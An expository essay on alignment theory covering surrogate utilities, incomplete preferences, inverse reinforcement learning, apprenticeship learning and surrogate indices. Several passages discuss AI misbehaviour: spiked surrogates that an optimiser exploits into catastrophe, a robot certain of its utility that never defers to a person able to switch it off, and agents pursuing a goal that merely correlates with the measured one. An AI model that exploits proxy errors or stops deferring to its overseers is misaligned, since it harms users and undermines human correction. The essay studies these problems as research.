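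The second theorem covers a continuous world, where a state is a point in a box with any number of dimensions. True utility and the surrogate are both continuous and reach both 0 and 1. The test draws states from a spread-out distribution (one with a probability density), and the surrogate passes if the probability that it is wrong by more than α is less than β. Some catastrophic surrogate passes however small α and β are, and whatever the user values. This surrogate has a spike that rises to a score of 1 at the user's worst state and is thin enough that the test will rarely hit it. Some other adjustments ensure that the surrogate still meets the theorem's conditions.

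These results are consistent with the guarantee that choosing by a score within ε of expected utility loses at most 2ε, because that guarantee requires the score to be within ε for every action. A test of average agreement doesn't limit how wrong the score can be in the few cases where it is wrong, and an optimiser will find those cases if the error makes them look good.

The theorems prove that some surrogates that pass the test are bad, but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, they don't give the probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked surrogate as unnatural and expect the most natural surrogates to be well aligned if the test is strong enough. Calculating a probability would require specifying how likely training is to produce each possible surrogate. They suggest assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but the probability of any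 particular function then depends heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

The theorems also concern unlimited optimising power, and a weaker optimiser may never find the spike. Suppose the surrogate for the 20-switch railway gives the crash a score of 1 and every other setting a correct 0.9. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all settings equally likely causes a crash with probability 0.014% when k = 50, and 99.8% when k = 200. Someone who had only watched the weaker agent would have had almost no warning. Cross and colleagues take results like theirs as a reason to limit optimisation, for instance with "quantilizers", which choose from the top-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer that picked at random from the top 1% of settings would crash the trains about once in 10,500 runs.

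Comparing the theorems suggests that a complete list has some value. A score that spikes at the user's worst state would usually violate the rule that the score must increase with every attribute. An agent that follows this rule may choose a poor point on the frontier, but it can't choose one that is worse than another available point in every respect. Near-perfect agreement on a random sample doesn't rule out such a choice.

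### When the user has no complete ranking

All of this assumes that the user has a single true utility, which ranks every pair of outcomes. But some pairs may be impossible to rank, and the founders of utility theory already had doubts about completeness, the assumption that every pair can be ranked. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern as finding it "very dubious" whether completeness is even a convenient idealisation. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of their theory without it. He thought all the axioms of expected utility were inaccurate as psychology, but found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

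A traveller choosing between flights might gladly pay $50 to save an hour and never pay more than $200, but have no settled rate in between. A set of utilities, one for each rate in that range, can represent this traveller. The two utilities at the ends are enough to check whether one flight is better than another under all of them, because each flight's utility changes linearly with the rate.

| Flight | Price | Hours | Utility at $50 an hour | Utility at $200 an hour |
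|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $300 | 4 | −5 | −11 |
| Fast, discounted | $290 | 4 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Cheap | $200 | 5 | −4.5 | −12 |
| Slow | $400 | 7 | −7.5 | −18 |

The traveller prefers one flight to another only if the utilities agree:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every utility u in the set

All of them rank the slow flight last and prefer the discounted fast flight to the same flight at full price. They disagree about how to rank the fast and cheap flights, so the traveller has no preference between those two. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent traveller would prefer the fast flight once it was discounted by $10, and this traveller still has no preference.

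Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in 2004 when such a set of utilities exists for preferences over lotteries. For a finite number of possible prizes, the conditions are that preferences are transitive and continuous, that every lottery is at least as good as itself, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes how they compare. These are the usual axioms without completeness. McCarthy and colleagues extend the analysis to more general settings and find that continuity is not always enough when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions. A preference that holds only when every utility agrees can also be read as the unanimous verdict of a group of people who each have complete preferences, an interpretation that *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions.

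No single number per flight can represent this traveller's preferences, even if we treat a tie as "no preference". The full-price fast flight and the discounted fast flight would each have to tie with the cheap flight. The two fast flights would then tie with each other, but the traveller prefers the discounted one. Any single-number surrogate therefore adds at least one ranking that the traveller doesn't have.

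This may not matter if the assistant only has to pick a flight. Call a flight permissible if no alternative is better by every utility in the set. An assistant that maximises a surrogate valuing an hour at $100 will always pick a permissible flight, because any alternative better by every utility would have scored higher. But this surrogate also scores the discounted fast flight 0.1 units above the cheap one. An assistant that treated that difference as the traveller's preference might pay a $5 fee to move them from the cheap flight to the discounted fast one, even though the traveller has no such preference.

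To avoid this, the features have to preserve where the utilities agree and disagree. Screening off must hold for each utility separately:

E[u | φ, a] = E[u | φ] for every utility u in the set and every available action a

A sufficient set of features must predict more than the average of the utilities. Suppose a stopover in an unfamiliar city raises a flight's value by one unit according to half of the utilities and lowers it by one unit according to the other half. The average stays the same, so a surrogate built on it could leave out the stopover and still choose a permissible flight. But an assistant without that feature couldn't tell when the user lacks a preference, and so wouldn't know when to leave the choice to them.

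### Are people's preferences really incomplete?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can have incomplete preferences. Its example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either better overall. The paper also cites two experimental studies, by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti, as evidence that real people have such preferences.

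The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a different account of such cases. Two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. On this view, parity is a fourth possible result of a comparison, which standard theory leaves out. Parity and incomparability pose much the same problem for a surrogate, since a small improvement to one option may not make it the better one, and giving each option a single number can't capture the relation between them.

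The person may instead have a complete ranking that they find hard to perceive, which would also explain why a small discount might not settle the choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish this case from one in which the person has several utilities that conflict. In the hard-to-perceive case, the person has one utility but can't tell two options apart when their utilities differ by less than some threshold.

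Observing when people hesitate could in principle show whether the problem is perception or conflict. If it is perception, hesitation should depend only on how close the options are overall. If it is conflict, people should hesitate more when each option has larger advantages over the other, so someone might choose easily between two similar flats but agonise over two very different countries.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend their criticism beyond completeness to what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment. This approach treats people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, equates rationality with maximising expected utility, and concludes that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of many people. They mainly object that preferences come from people's reasons and values, and that a record of preferences leaves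 the reasons out. If an assistant knows only that a traveller chose flight A over flight B, it has no basis for predicting what they will think of a new kind of flight.

Part of this criticism applies to features as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that treating values such as helpfulness as features, which a utility function then adds up, oversimplifies what the words mean. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Similarly, one has to compare a research paper with an existing field to judge whether it is novel. These are good reasons to distrust short lists of simple measurements, but weaker reasons to distrust sufficiency itself, because the definition allows any feature, however complicated, as long as someone can observe it.

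"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several separate values, weighs those values against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides, possibly with some pairs of options still unranked. The paper considers learning a single reward function suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Booking a flight is probably one of these. For a general-purpose assistant, the paper would replace the user's preferences with standards appropriate to the role, which the people affected should negotiate. This changes the assistant's goal, but its designers would still need features to judge whether it was meeting the standards.

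### What a forced choice hides

Benavoli and colleagues show how an agent can go wrong by assuming that the user's preferences are complete. In their assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but must learn it from the person's choices. The robot can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the proposal or switches the robot off.

In the first case, a person has one utility but sometimes chooses wrongly. If the robot is certain that it knows the utility, deferring is never its best action, because it expects to choose correctly and expects the person to make occasional mistakes. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that learned a single best estimate of the utility, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred.

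Next they consider a person with two conflicting utilities, ν₁ and ν₂, who is perfectly rational but has to pick one option from each pair. They assume that the person picks by the weighted average

w ν₁ + (1 − w) ν₂

with a weight, w, that varies somewhat from one choice to the next. Our traveller might book the cheap flight on Monday and the fast one on Thursday, without having learned anything or made a mistake on either day. A robot that assumes a single utility will take the reversal as an error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the choices look approximately like those of someone with a single utility and random noise, with the most noise where the two utilities conflict. So a robot that is certain of its estimate will stop deferring to a person who has done nothing irrational.

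The proposed remedy is to let people say they can't compare two options. The robot learns several utilities and compares actions on all of them at once. If the person is rational, then by the robot's own standard no other action is better than deferring to them. In one demonstration, the robot recovered the general shape of two hidden utilities from 100 choices in which the person could keep more than one option.

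Even when the robot allows for incomparability, deferring is still a losing action if the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain of the utilities. A robot that accounts for its uncertainty may defer without any change to how it models preferences. Forced choices are therefore one of several causes of misplaced confidence.

### Acting without a ranking

In the version of the game with several utilities, Benavoli and colleagues say the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable. But an assistant that does nothing while the fares rise has in effect made a choice, and the user may like the result less than either flight. An agent needs some way to act even when the user's preferences don't rank its options.

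Benavoli and colleagues mention a method that people seem to use. They first narrow the options to those that no other option beats, then pick among these by some secondary criterion, often with an element of chance. The assistant could discard the slow flight and the full-price fast one, then choose between the remaining two by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the earlier departure.

Arbitrary choices can add up to a loss, however. Suppose the assistant holds the discounted fast flight, swaps it for the cheap one, and then swaps the cheap one for the full-price fast one. Each swap is permissible because the traveller has no preference between the two flights involved. But the traveller ends up with the original flight for $10 more, which is worse by every utility in the set.

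Economists call such a sequence a money pump, and it is a standard argument for completeness. It works only against an agent that ignores its past choices. The assistant can avoid the loss by refusing to swap into any flight that is worse than one it has already given up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves more generally that agents with incomplete preferences can follow a choice rule that protects them from sequences in which their preferences force them to accept a sure loss, and from sequences like the swaps above, in which their preferences merely permit one.

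An observer who saw only the final bookings might still describe the assistant as having a complete ranking. If it always took the cheap flight, for example, it would seem to value an hour at less than $100. But that ranking would describe the assistant's rule for breaking deadlocks, so the observer would be wrong to attribute it to the traveller.

When neither of two flights is better, it matters little who chooses. Someone deciding whether to emigrate has more reason to make the choice themselves. On Chang's view, this is partly because people can commit to one of two options that are on a par, and so give themselves a reason to favour it. If so, the choice helps to determine what the person values, and an agent could not have found the answer beforehand in any features of the person's past behaviour.

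## Can an agent serve a user by matching observed behaviour, without learning what the user values?

For routine choices such as flights, the user's past behaviour is a better guide. An assistant could use it to work out what the user values and then act on those values. Or it could aim for the same pattern of results that the user gets, without learning why the user wants it.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

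In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives every situation a number, and the software looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and this set is always infinite.

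*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives several reasons. If every situation has the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best. And two rewards that differ in more than scale may both fit what the person did, as "long trips" and "tiring trips" did before flight C.

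Another change to the reward, called potential shaping, is harder to spot. It takes any function ψ of the situation and, at each step, adds ψ for the current situation and subtracts the expected ψ for the next one. On average, these terms cancel over the whole sequence, except for ψ at the start, which no policy can change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under a standard model of slightly noisy choice in a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations the person never reaches.

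Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can ignore rescaling and potential shaping, because neither ever changes the best policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough to find an optimal policy. This is another case of decision sufficiency, and it too depends on the available options. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) warn in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that rewards that explain the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

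Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that an observer can determine a person's reward up to a constant from their noisy choices, if the observer sees those choices under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a learned reward can carry over to new environments even when the observer can't fully determine the reward, provided that actions affect the original environments in independent enough ways.

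### Behaviour doesn't show how rational someone is

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because for any R, some planner produces the observed policy. One such planner ignores its input and always produces that policy. Further observation can't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly.

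Suppose a traveller always books flight A and never the tiring night flight, C. Perhaps they value arriving rested and choose well. But they might also care about nothing and book out of habit, or want to arrive tired and reliably choose the opposite of what they want. In the model from Jeon and colleagues, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its reward). This model can't distinguish the first explanation from the last, because reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability the same.

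Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't settle the matter in favour of the sensible explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy, and the habit explanation contains almost nothing else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic explanation, with human values and human biases, is longer. The perverse explanation is the realistic one with two minus signs added, so it is about as long. These results are only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

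If nothing narrows down the reward, any policy the agent follows will, for some possible reward, have a regret (its shortfall from the best policy) of at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the person's values or planner, which no observation can supply. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

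Most methods assume that people choose nearly rationally. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this only a little, allowing any behaviour that a slightly different reward would explain. A demonstrator who chooses slightly more or less consistently than the learner assumes falls only a little short by the learner's standard, because the shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch. But a user who systematically avoids what is good for them departs too far from rational choice for this relaxation to cover.

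### Matching without knowing the weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round the ambiguity. They assume that the reward in a situation *s* is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s). The designer chooses the features, φ, and nobody knows the weights, *w*. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The discounted feature expectations of a policy π are then

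μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π ]

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), list how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the weights w come outside the expectation, and the policy's total expected reward is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good, whatever the weights are.

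Policies that nearly match are nearly as good. Let μ(E) be the feature expectations of the person giving the demonstration, whom Abbeel and Ng call the expert, and suppose that the length of *w*, written ||w||, is at most 1. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ(E))| ≤ ||w|| × ||μ(π) − μ(E)|| ≤ ||μ(π) − μ(E)||

The first inequality (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality) holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second uses the limit on ||w||.

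Suppose a user flies every month, and an assistant records whether each flight was direct and whether the user had a window seat. Let γ be 0.9, so that a feature present on every trip adds up to 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). The user always flies direct and has a window seat on 40% of trips, so μ(E) = (10, 4). The assistant's bookings are direct 97% of the time and include a window seat 44% of the time, so μ(π) = (9.7, 4.4). These are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart, so no weights of length 1 can make the assistant's bookings more than 0.5 worse than the user's own. If w = (0.6, 0.8), the assistant's bookings score 9.34 and the user's score 9.2. The worst case is w = (0.6, −0.8), where the user dislikes window seats and the assistant's bookings score 2.3 to the user's 2.8.

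The proof assumes nothing about why the user books these flights or how well the user chooses, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't undermine it. The assistant will serve the user's true values about as well as the user does, whether the bookings come from good judgement, habit or perversity. Matching also avoids the problem with trade-off proxies, because the assistant doesn't have to weigh the features correctly, though it still needs the right features.

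### How the algorithm finds a match

An agent can't choose its feature expectations directly, so it has to search for policies that produce them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does this in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, *t*.
3. If *t* is no larger than a chosen tolerance, ε, stop.
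4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Calculate the new policy's feature expectations and add it to the list.
6. Go back to step 2.

At the end, a person can look through the list and pick a policy, or the agent can mix the policies by choosing one at random at the start and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its policies, and some mixture always has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

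Suppose the flight assistant starts with a policy that gives (7.9, 3.05). The weights that most favour the user are then about (0.91, 0.41). Suppose the best policy for those weights gives (9.9, 4.55). When the algorithm returns to step 2, the widest margin is 0.5, at weights of (0.6, −0.8). If the tolerance is 0.5, the algorithm stops. A mixture of 90% of the second policy and 10% of the first gives (9.7, 4.4), the match in the example.

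The last set of weights penalises window seats, even if the user likes them. Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from every imitation so far. The algorithm then tries to find a policy whose behaviour the classifier would label as the expert's.

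Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, *k*. They also prove how many demonstrations are enough to estimate μ(E). To come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For the flight example, with a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 7,000 complete booking histories, and a user has only one. But the formula covers the worst case, and the experiments used much less data. In a driving simulator, one author demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm appeared to reproduce every style, but the researchers could judge this only by eye because there was no true reward to check against. In a grid world where the researchers knew the true reward, the algorithm approached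 the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions directly.

### What a missing feature costs

Now suppose the user also values arriving rested, with a weight of 0.5, and manages it on 30% of trips, for a discounted total of 3. The assistant has no data on tiredness and happens to book only night flights, so its total is 0. The user's own bookings are worth 9.2 + 1.5 = 10.7, while the assistant's are still worth 9.34. The loss is 1.36, although the match on the two recorded features is as close as before. (The three weights together have a length of 1.12. Scaling them down to length 1 would reduce the loss to 1.22, which is still more than twice the supposed maximum.)

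To see the general form of the error, write the true reward as w·φ(s) + e(s), where *e* is the part that the features miss and is never further from zero than some number *h*. The loss is then

w·(μ(E) − μ(π)) + E[Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) | E] − E[Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) | π] ≤ ε + 2h/(1 − γ)

Matching keeps the first term within ε. Each of the other two is a discounted sum of numbers no larger than *h*, so it can't exceed h(1 + γ + γ² + …) = h/(1 − γ), and together they add at most 2h/(1 − γ). Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* includes the same term in its guarantee.

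In the example, arriving rested adds either 0 or 0.5 to a trip. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect the comparison, so *e* can be −0.25 or 0.25, and the extra term is 2 × 0.25/0.1 = 5. The bound on the loss rises from 0.5 to 5.5, even though this feature has less weight than either of the others. With γ at 0.99, the extra term would be 50.

The actual loss from a missing feature is its weight times the difference between the two policies' totals, here 0.5 × 3. The loss is zero if the agent happens to match the user on that feature. An assistant that copied the user's individual bookings would match the user on every feature, recorded or not, but only in situations where it had seen the user choose. Feature matching also covers unfamiliar situations, but step 4 maximises a score that omits the missing feature, which can itself be harmful.

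### Units, ties and averages

The guarantee also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose an engineer records window seats on a scale from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1. The user's total is then 0.4, so an assistant that never books a window seat is within the tolerance of 0.5. A user with the original weights would still lose 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the length of *w* is at most 1, and on the new scale the weight on window seats alone is 8. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) raises this objection and shows that with badly chosen scales, a policy within ε of the expert can be arbitrarily worse than the expert.

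Neu and Szepesvári propose looking for a reward whose optimal policy chooses the same actions as the expert, which makes the units of the features matter much less. In a 10-by-10 grid world with noise added to the features, the best version of their method had an average error of 0.016, against 0.247 for Abbeel and Ng's. The comparison slightly favours their method, because it measures error as the difference between the policy's actions and the expert's, which their method tries to minimise and Abbeel and Ng's doesn't.

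Many policies can have the same feature expectations, or nearly the same. An assistant could book a window seat with probability 40% on every trip, or book one on each of the first five trips and then never again. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the expected discounted totals of window seats are 4 and about 4.1. If the user's values are a discounted weighted sum of features, the two policies are almost equally good, but few users would consider them so.

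The most popular method of breaking such ties is maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer attribute to Ziebart. Among all the policies that match the expert's feature expectations, it selects the one with the largest value of

E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

which measures how random the policy's actions are, given the situation in which it takes each one. The idea is to assume no more about the expert than the data support. In the example, this would select the 40% policy. To find such a policy, the algorithm sets a weight for each feature, finds the best policy for those weights with a bonus for randomness, adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. The final weights serve as an estimate of the reward.

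Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Ordinary entropy also counts the randomness in what happens after the action, so maximising it would favour gambles when outcomes are uncertain. For example, an assistant might book a tight connection just because it is hard to predict whether the user will make it.

This tie-breaker can't recover information that the features lack. If the day of the week is not a feature and doesn't affect the others, the assistant will spread its bookings across the week, even for someone who has flown on Tuesdays for years.

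Matching averages also ignores how much risk the user would accept. In the 90:10 mixture, for example, the second policy is worth 9.58 to a user with weights (0.6, 0.8), and the first only 7.18. The average of 9.34 is better than the user's own 9.2, but a cautious user might not want a one-in-ten chance of years of worse flights.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, have the agent match the whole distribution of the user's total reward. They measure the mismatch by the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. If that area is at most ε, the average rewards differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst 5% of cases differ by at most 20ε. To match the distribution, the agent's policy needs memory, because people often take more or less risk depending on how well things have gone so far. Even in a three-step problem where each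 step's reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy that depends only on the current situation can leave a mismatch of 0.5 or more.

Lazzati and Metelli also prove that an agent can reproduce the expert's distribution exactly without remembering its full history. Its policy only has to depend on the current situation, the time and the total reward so far. But the agent needs to know the reward function to keep that running total. When the reward is unknown, Lazzati and Metelli require a match for every possible reward function, which is a much harder problem.

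A designer can account for some non-linear values just by adding features. If a user cares about window seats only on direct flights, the designer can add "direct with a window seat" as a third feature. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every combination of situation and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward function. But every added feature increases the number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee.

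### Doing better than the user

An agent that matches the user is guaranteed to do almost as well as the user but, as Syed and Schapire observe, "also almost as badly". In the flight example, the second policy alone would have given the user 9.58, but the algorithm mixed in a worse policy to match the user's own bookings more closely.

Syed and Schapire show how an agent can get past this limit if it knows which features are good and which are bad. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the weights that make the policy do worst compared with the expert. The weights must match the known signs, so a feature the user likes can't get a negative weight. In this game, the agent can always do at least as well as the expert, and sometimes better. An assistant that knew the user liked both direct flights and window seats could use the second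 policy alone, which would lose at most 0.1 and could gain 0.55.

They tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road.

| Demonstrator | Method | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver, indifferent to collisions | Matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Known signs | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow driver, trying to crash | Matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
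| | Known signs | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Known signs | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The agent that matched behaviour had exactly the same collision rates as the two drivers it copied. The agent that knew each feature's sign, meaning whether more of that feature is good or bad, improved on both drivers, and it drove just as safely with no demonstration. But the signs are information about what people value, and the researchers supplied them. If the designer is unsure of a sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If every feature appears in both forms, the agent goes back to imitating the expert.

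### New situations

The user's feature expectations describe what the user did with the options available at the time. If the airline cancels its direct flights, (10, 4) is no longer possible. The closest available match may not be what the user would choose, so the assistant now needs the weights.

If it can get them, for instance by asking the user to compare a few options, it doesn't have to start again. Successor features are running totals, much like μ(π), but for every situation *s* and action *a*:

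ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ψ(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Once the agent has stored these totals for a policy, it can calculate the policy's value under any new weights as w·ψ(s, a), with no further learning. If the user stopped caring about direct flights and wanted only window seats, the assistant could calculate that its second policy was worth 4.55 and its first 3.05. But the totals are valid only while actions keep the same consequences, so the assistant would have to recalculate them if the timetable changed.

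Knowing what an agent values may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system that maximises expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect. They assume this model correctly predicts the results of the system's decisions in the training environment. An observer sees those decisions and their results, including the utility, and tries to work out which decisions the system might make in other environments.

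In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Its new patients also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain value, which 40% of the training patients had without it. Half of those training patients would do well on treatment 0 and all of them on treatment 1, which is 20% and 40% of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would do at that blood pressure, so the AI could believe that treatment 0 would succeed in anything from 20% to 80% of all cases, and treatment 1 in anything from 40% to 100%. Because these ranges overlap, two AI systems that behaved identically in training could choose different treatments.

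Bellot and colleagues prove that this comparison of ranges is exact. When outcomes are simply good or bad, an observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

P(good, z | d) > P(good, z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)

where *z* is the value that the new situation imposes. The left side is the worst that the AI could believe about d, and the right side is the best it could believe about d*. Rare values of *z* make the right side large, so behaviour is most informative about new situations that often occurred in training. For example, if 90% of patients already had the new blood pressure, and the data showed good outcomes at that pressure for 80% of all patients with d and 20% with d*, the observer could rule out d*, because 0.8 is more than 0.2 + 0.1. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the ranges further.

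If the AI learns that something about the environment has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision it might make, however much of its behaviour they have seen. The observer also can't tell from behaviour whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person's membership of a protected group doesn't affect the outcome. The proofs don't depend on how the agent works internally, so the same limits apply to an assistant trying to predict a user who makes decisions in this way.

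The observer may also be wrong about what the AI is maximising, if training has taught it to pursue something merely correlated with the measured utility. If nobody knows how the two are related, the observer again can't rule anything out from the AI's behaviour. In the medical example, suppose the AI's own goal is met in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good. From the original data, the observer could then conclude only that the AI rates treatment 1 at most 0.64 below treatment 0. If the observer knew the AI's goal, that limit would be 0.4.

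## When can an early signal stand in for a later outcome?

Much of what a user values becomes clear only months or years after the agent has acted. A travel assistant can find out within two weeks whether a user has complained about a booking, but not whether they will still be glad of the service a year later. Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure tumour shrinkage instead. Statisticians have since worked out when an early signal can stand in for a later outcome.

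### Three conditions

Suppose the assistant's developer is considering a new booking rule that would allow 90 minutes for connections instead of 40. The outcome of interest, Y, is how users rate the service out of ten after a year. The developer has two sets of data, and neither is enough alone. One comes from an experiment in which half the users have the new rule, but only two weeks have passed. The other consists of older records that cover a full year, but nobody in them had the new rule.

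| Data | Booking rule, A | Background, X | Early signals, S | Rating after a year, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Old or new | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Older records | Old only | Known | Known | Known |

The background, X, is what the developer knew about a user beforehand, such as how often they fly. The early signals, S, are features like complaints and cancellations.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give three conditions under which the two sets together reveal how the rule affects the rating:

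1. Unconfoundedness. Among users with the same background, the rule a user gets is unrelated to how they would respond to either rule. Assigning the rules at random guarantees this.
2. Surrogacy. For someone who already knows a user's early signals and background, learning which rule the user had adds no information about the later outcome. In symbols, Y ⊥ A | S, X within the experiment.
3. Comparability. Users with the same early signals and background have the same distribution of later outcomes in both sets of data. The older records must also contain users like each of those in the experiment.

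Surrogacy is also called the Prentice condition, after Ross Prentice, who proposed it for clinical trials in 1989. It is screening off with the early signals and background as the features and Y in place of utility, though it is slightly stronger because it concerns the whole distribution of Y, not just the average. Earlier work on surrogates also relied on comparability, but Athey and colleagues know of nobody who had stated it before.

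### Building the surrogate index

The surrogate index is the average later outcome, in the older records, of people with given early signals and background:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, older records]

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the only early signal is whether a user complains within two weeks, and that background makes no difference. The developer can then proceed as follows:

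1. In the older records, find the average rating after a year. Say it is 4 among users who complained early and 7 among those who did not.
2. In the experiment, give each user who complained a 4 and each other user a 7.
3. Average these numbers under each rule. If 20% complained under the old rule, its average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.4. If 10% complained under the new rule, its average is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.7.
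4. Subtract. The new rule raises the rating by an estimated 0.3.

Nobody in the experiment has given a rating yet, so it may seem surprising that this can equal the true effect. For users with the new rule, the argument runs:

E[Y | new] = E[ E[Y | S, X, new] | new ] = E[ E[Y | S, X] | new ] = E[ index(S, X) | new ]

The first step holds because averaging the averages gives the overall average. The second uses surrogacy to drop the rule from the inner average, and the third uses comparability to take that inner average from the older records instead of the experiment. The same steps work for the old rule, so the difference between the two average indices equals the difference between the two average ratings. Under unconfoundedness, that difference is the effect of the rule.

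With several early signals, the index weights each one by how well it predicts the outcome. In a linear model, this means multiplying the action's effect on each signal by that signal's coefficient in a regression of the outcome on all the signals, then adding the results. The regression sets the weights, so nobody has to judge whether a complaint matters more than a cancellation, but it can't supply information that the signals lack.

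Adding signals makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a school programme that raises later wages by improving maths, language and social skills. A maths test alone would miss the gains in language and social skills. In another example, clicks on adverts predicted purchases as long as the adverts were informative. Someone who judged a clickbait advert by its clicks alone would overrate it, and also counting the time people spent on the website afterwards would reduce the error.

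### Six quarters for nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group, and others later tracked their employment for nine years (36 quarters). Athey and colleagues treated one site, Riverside, as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls, and set aside its long-term results. They used three other sites, with 13,725 people, as the older records, and set aside the information on who had joined the programme there.

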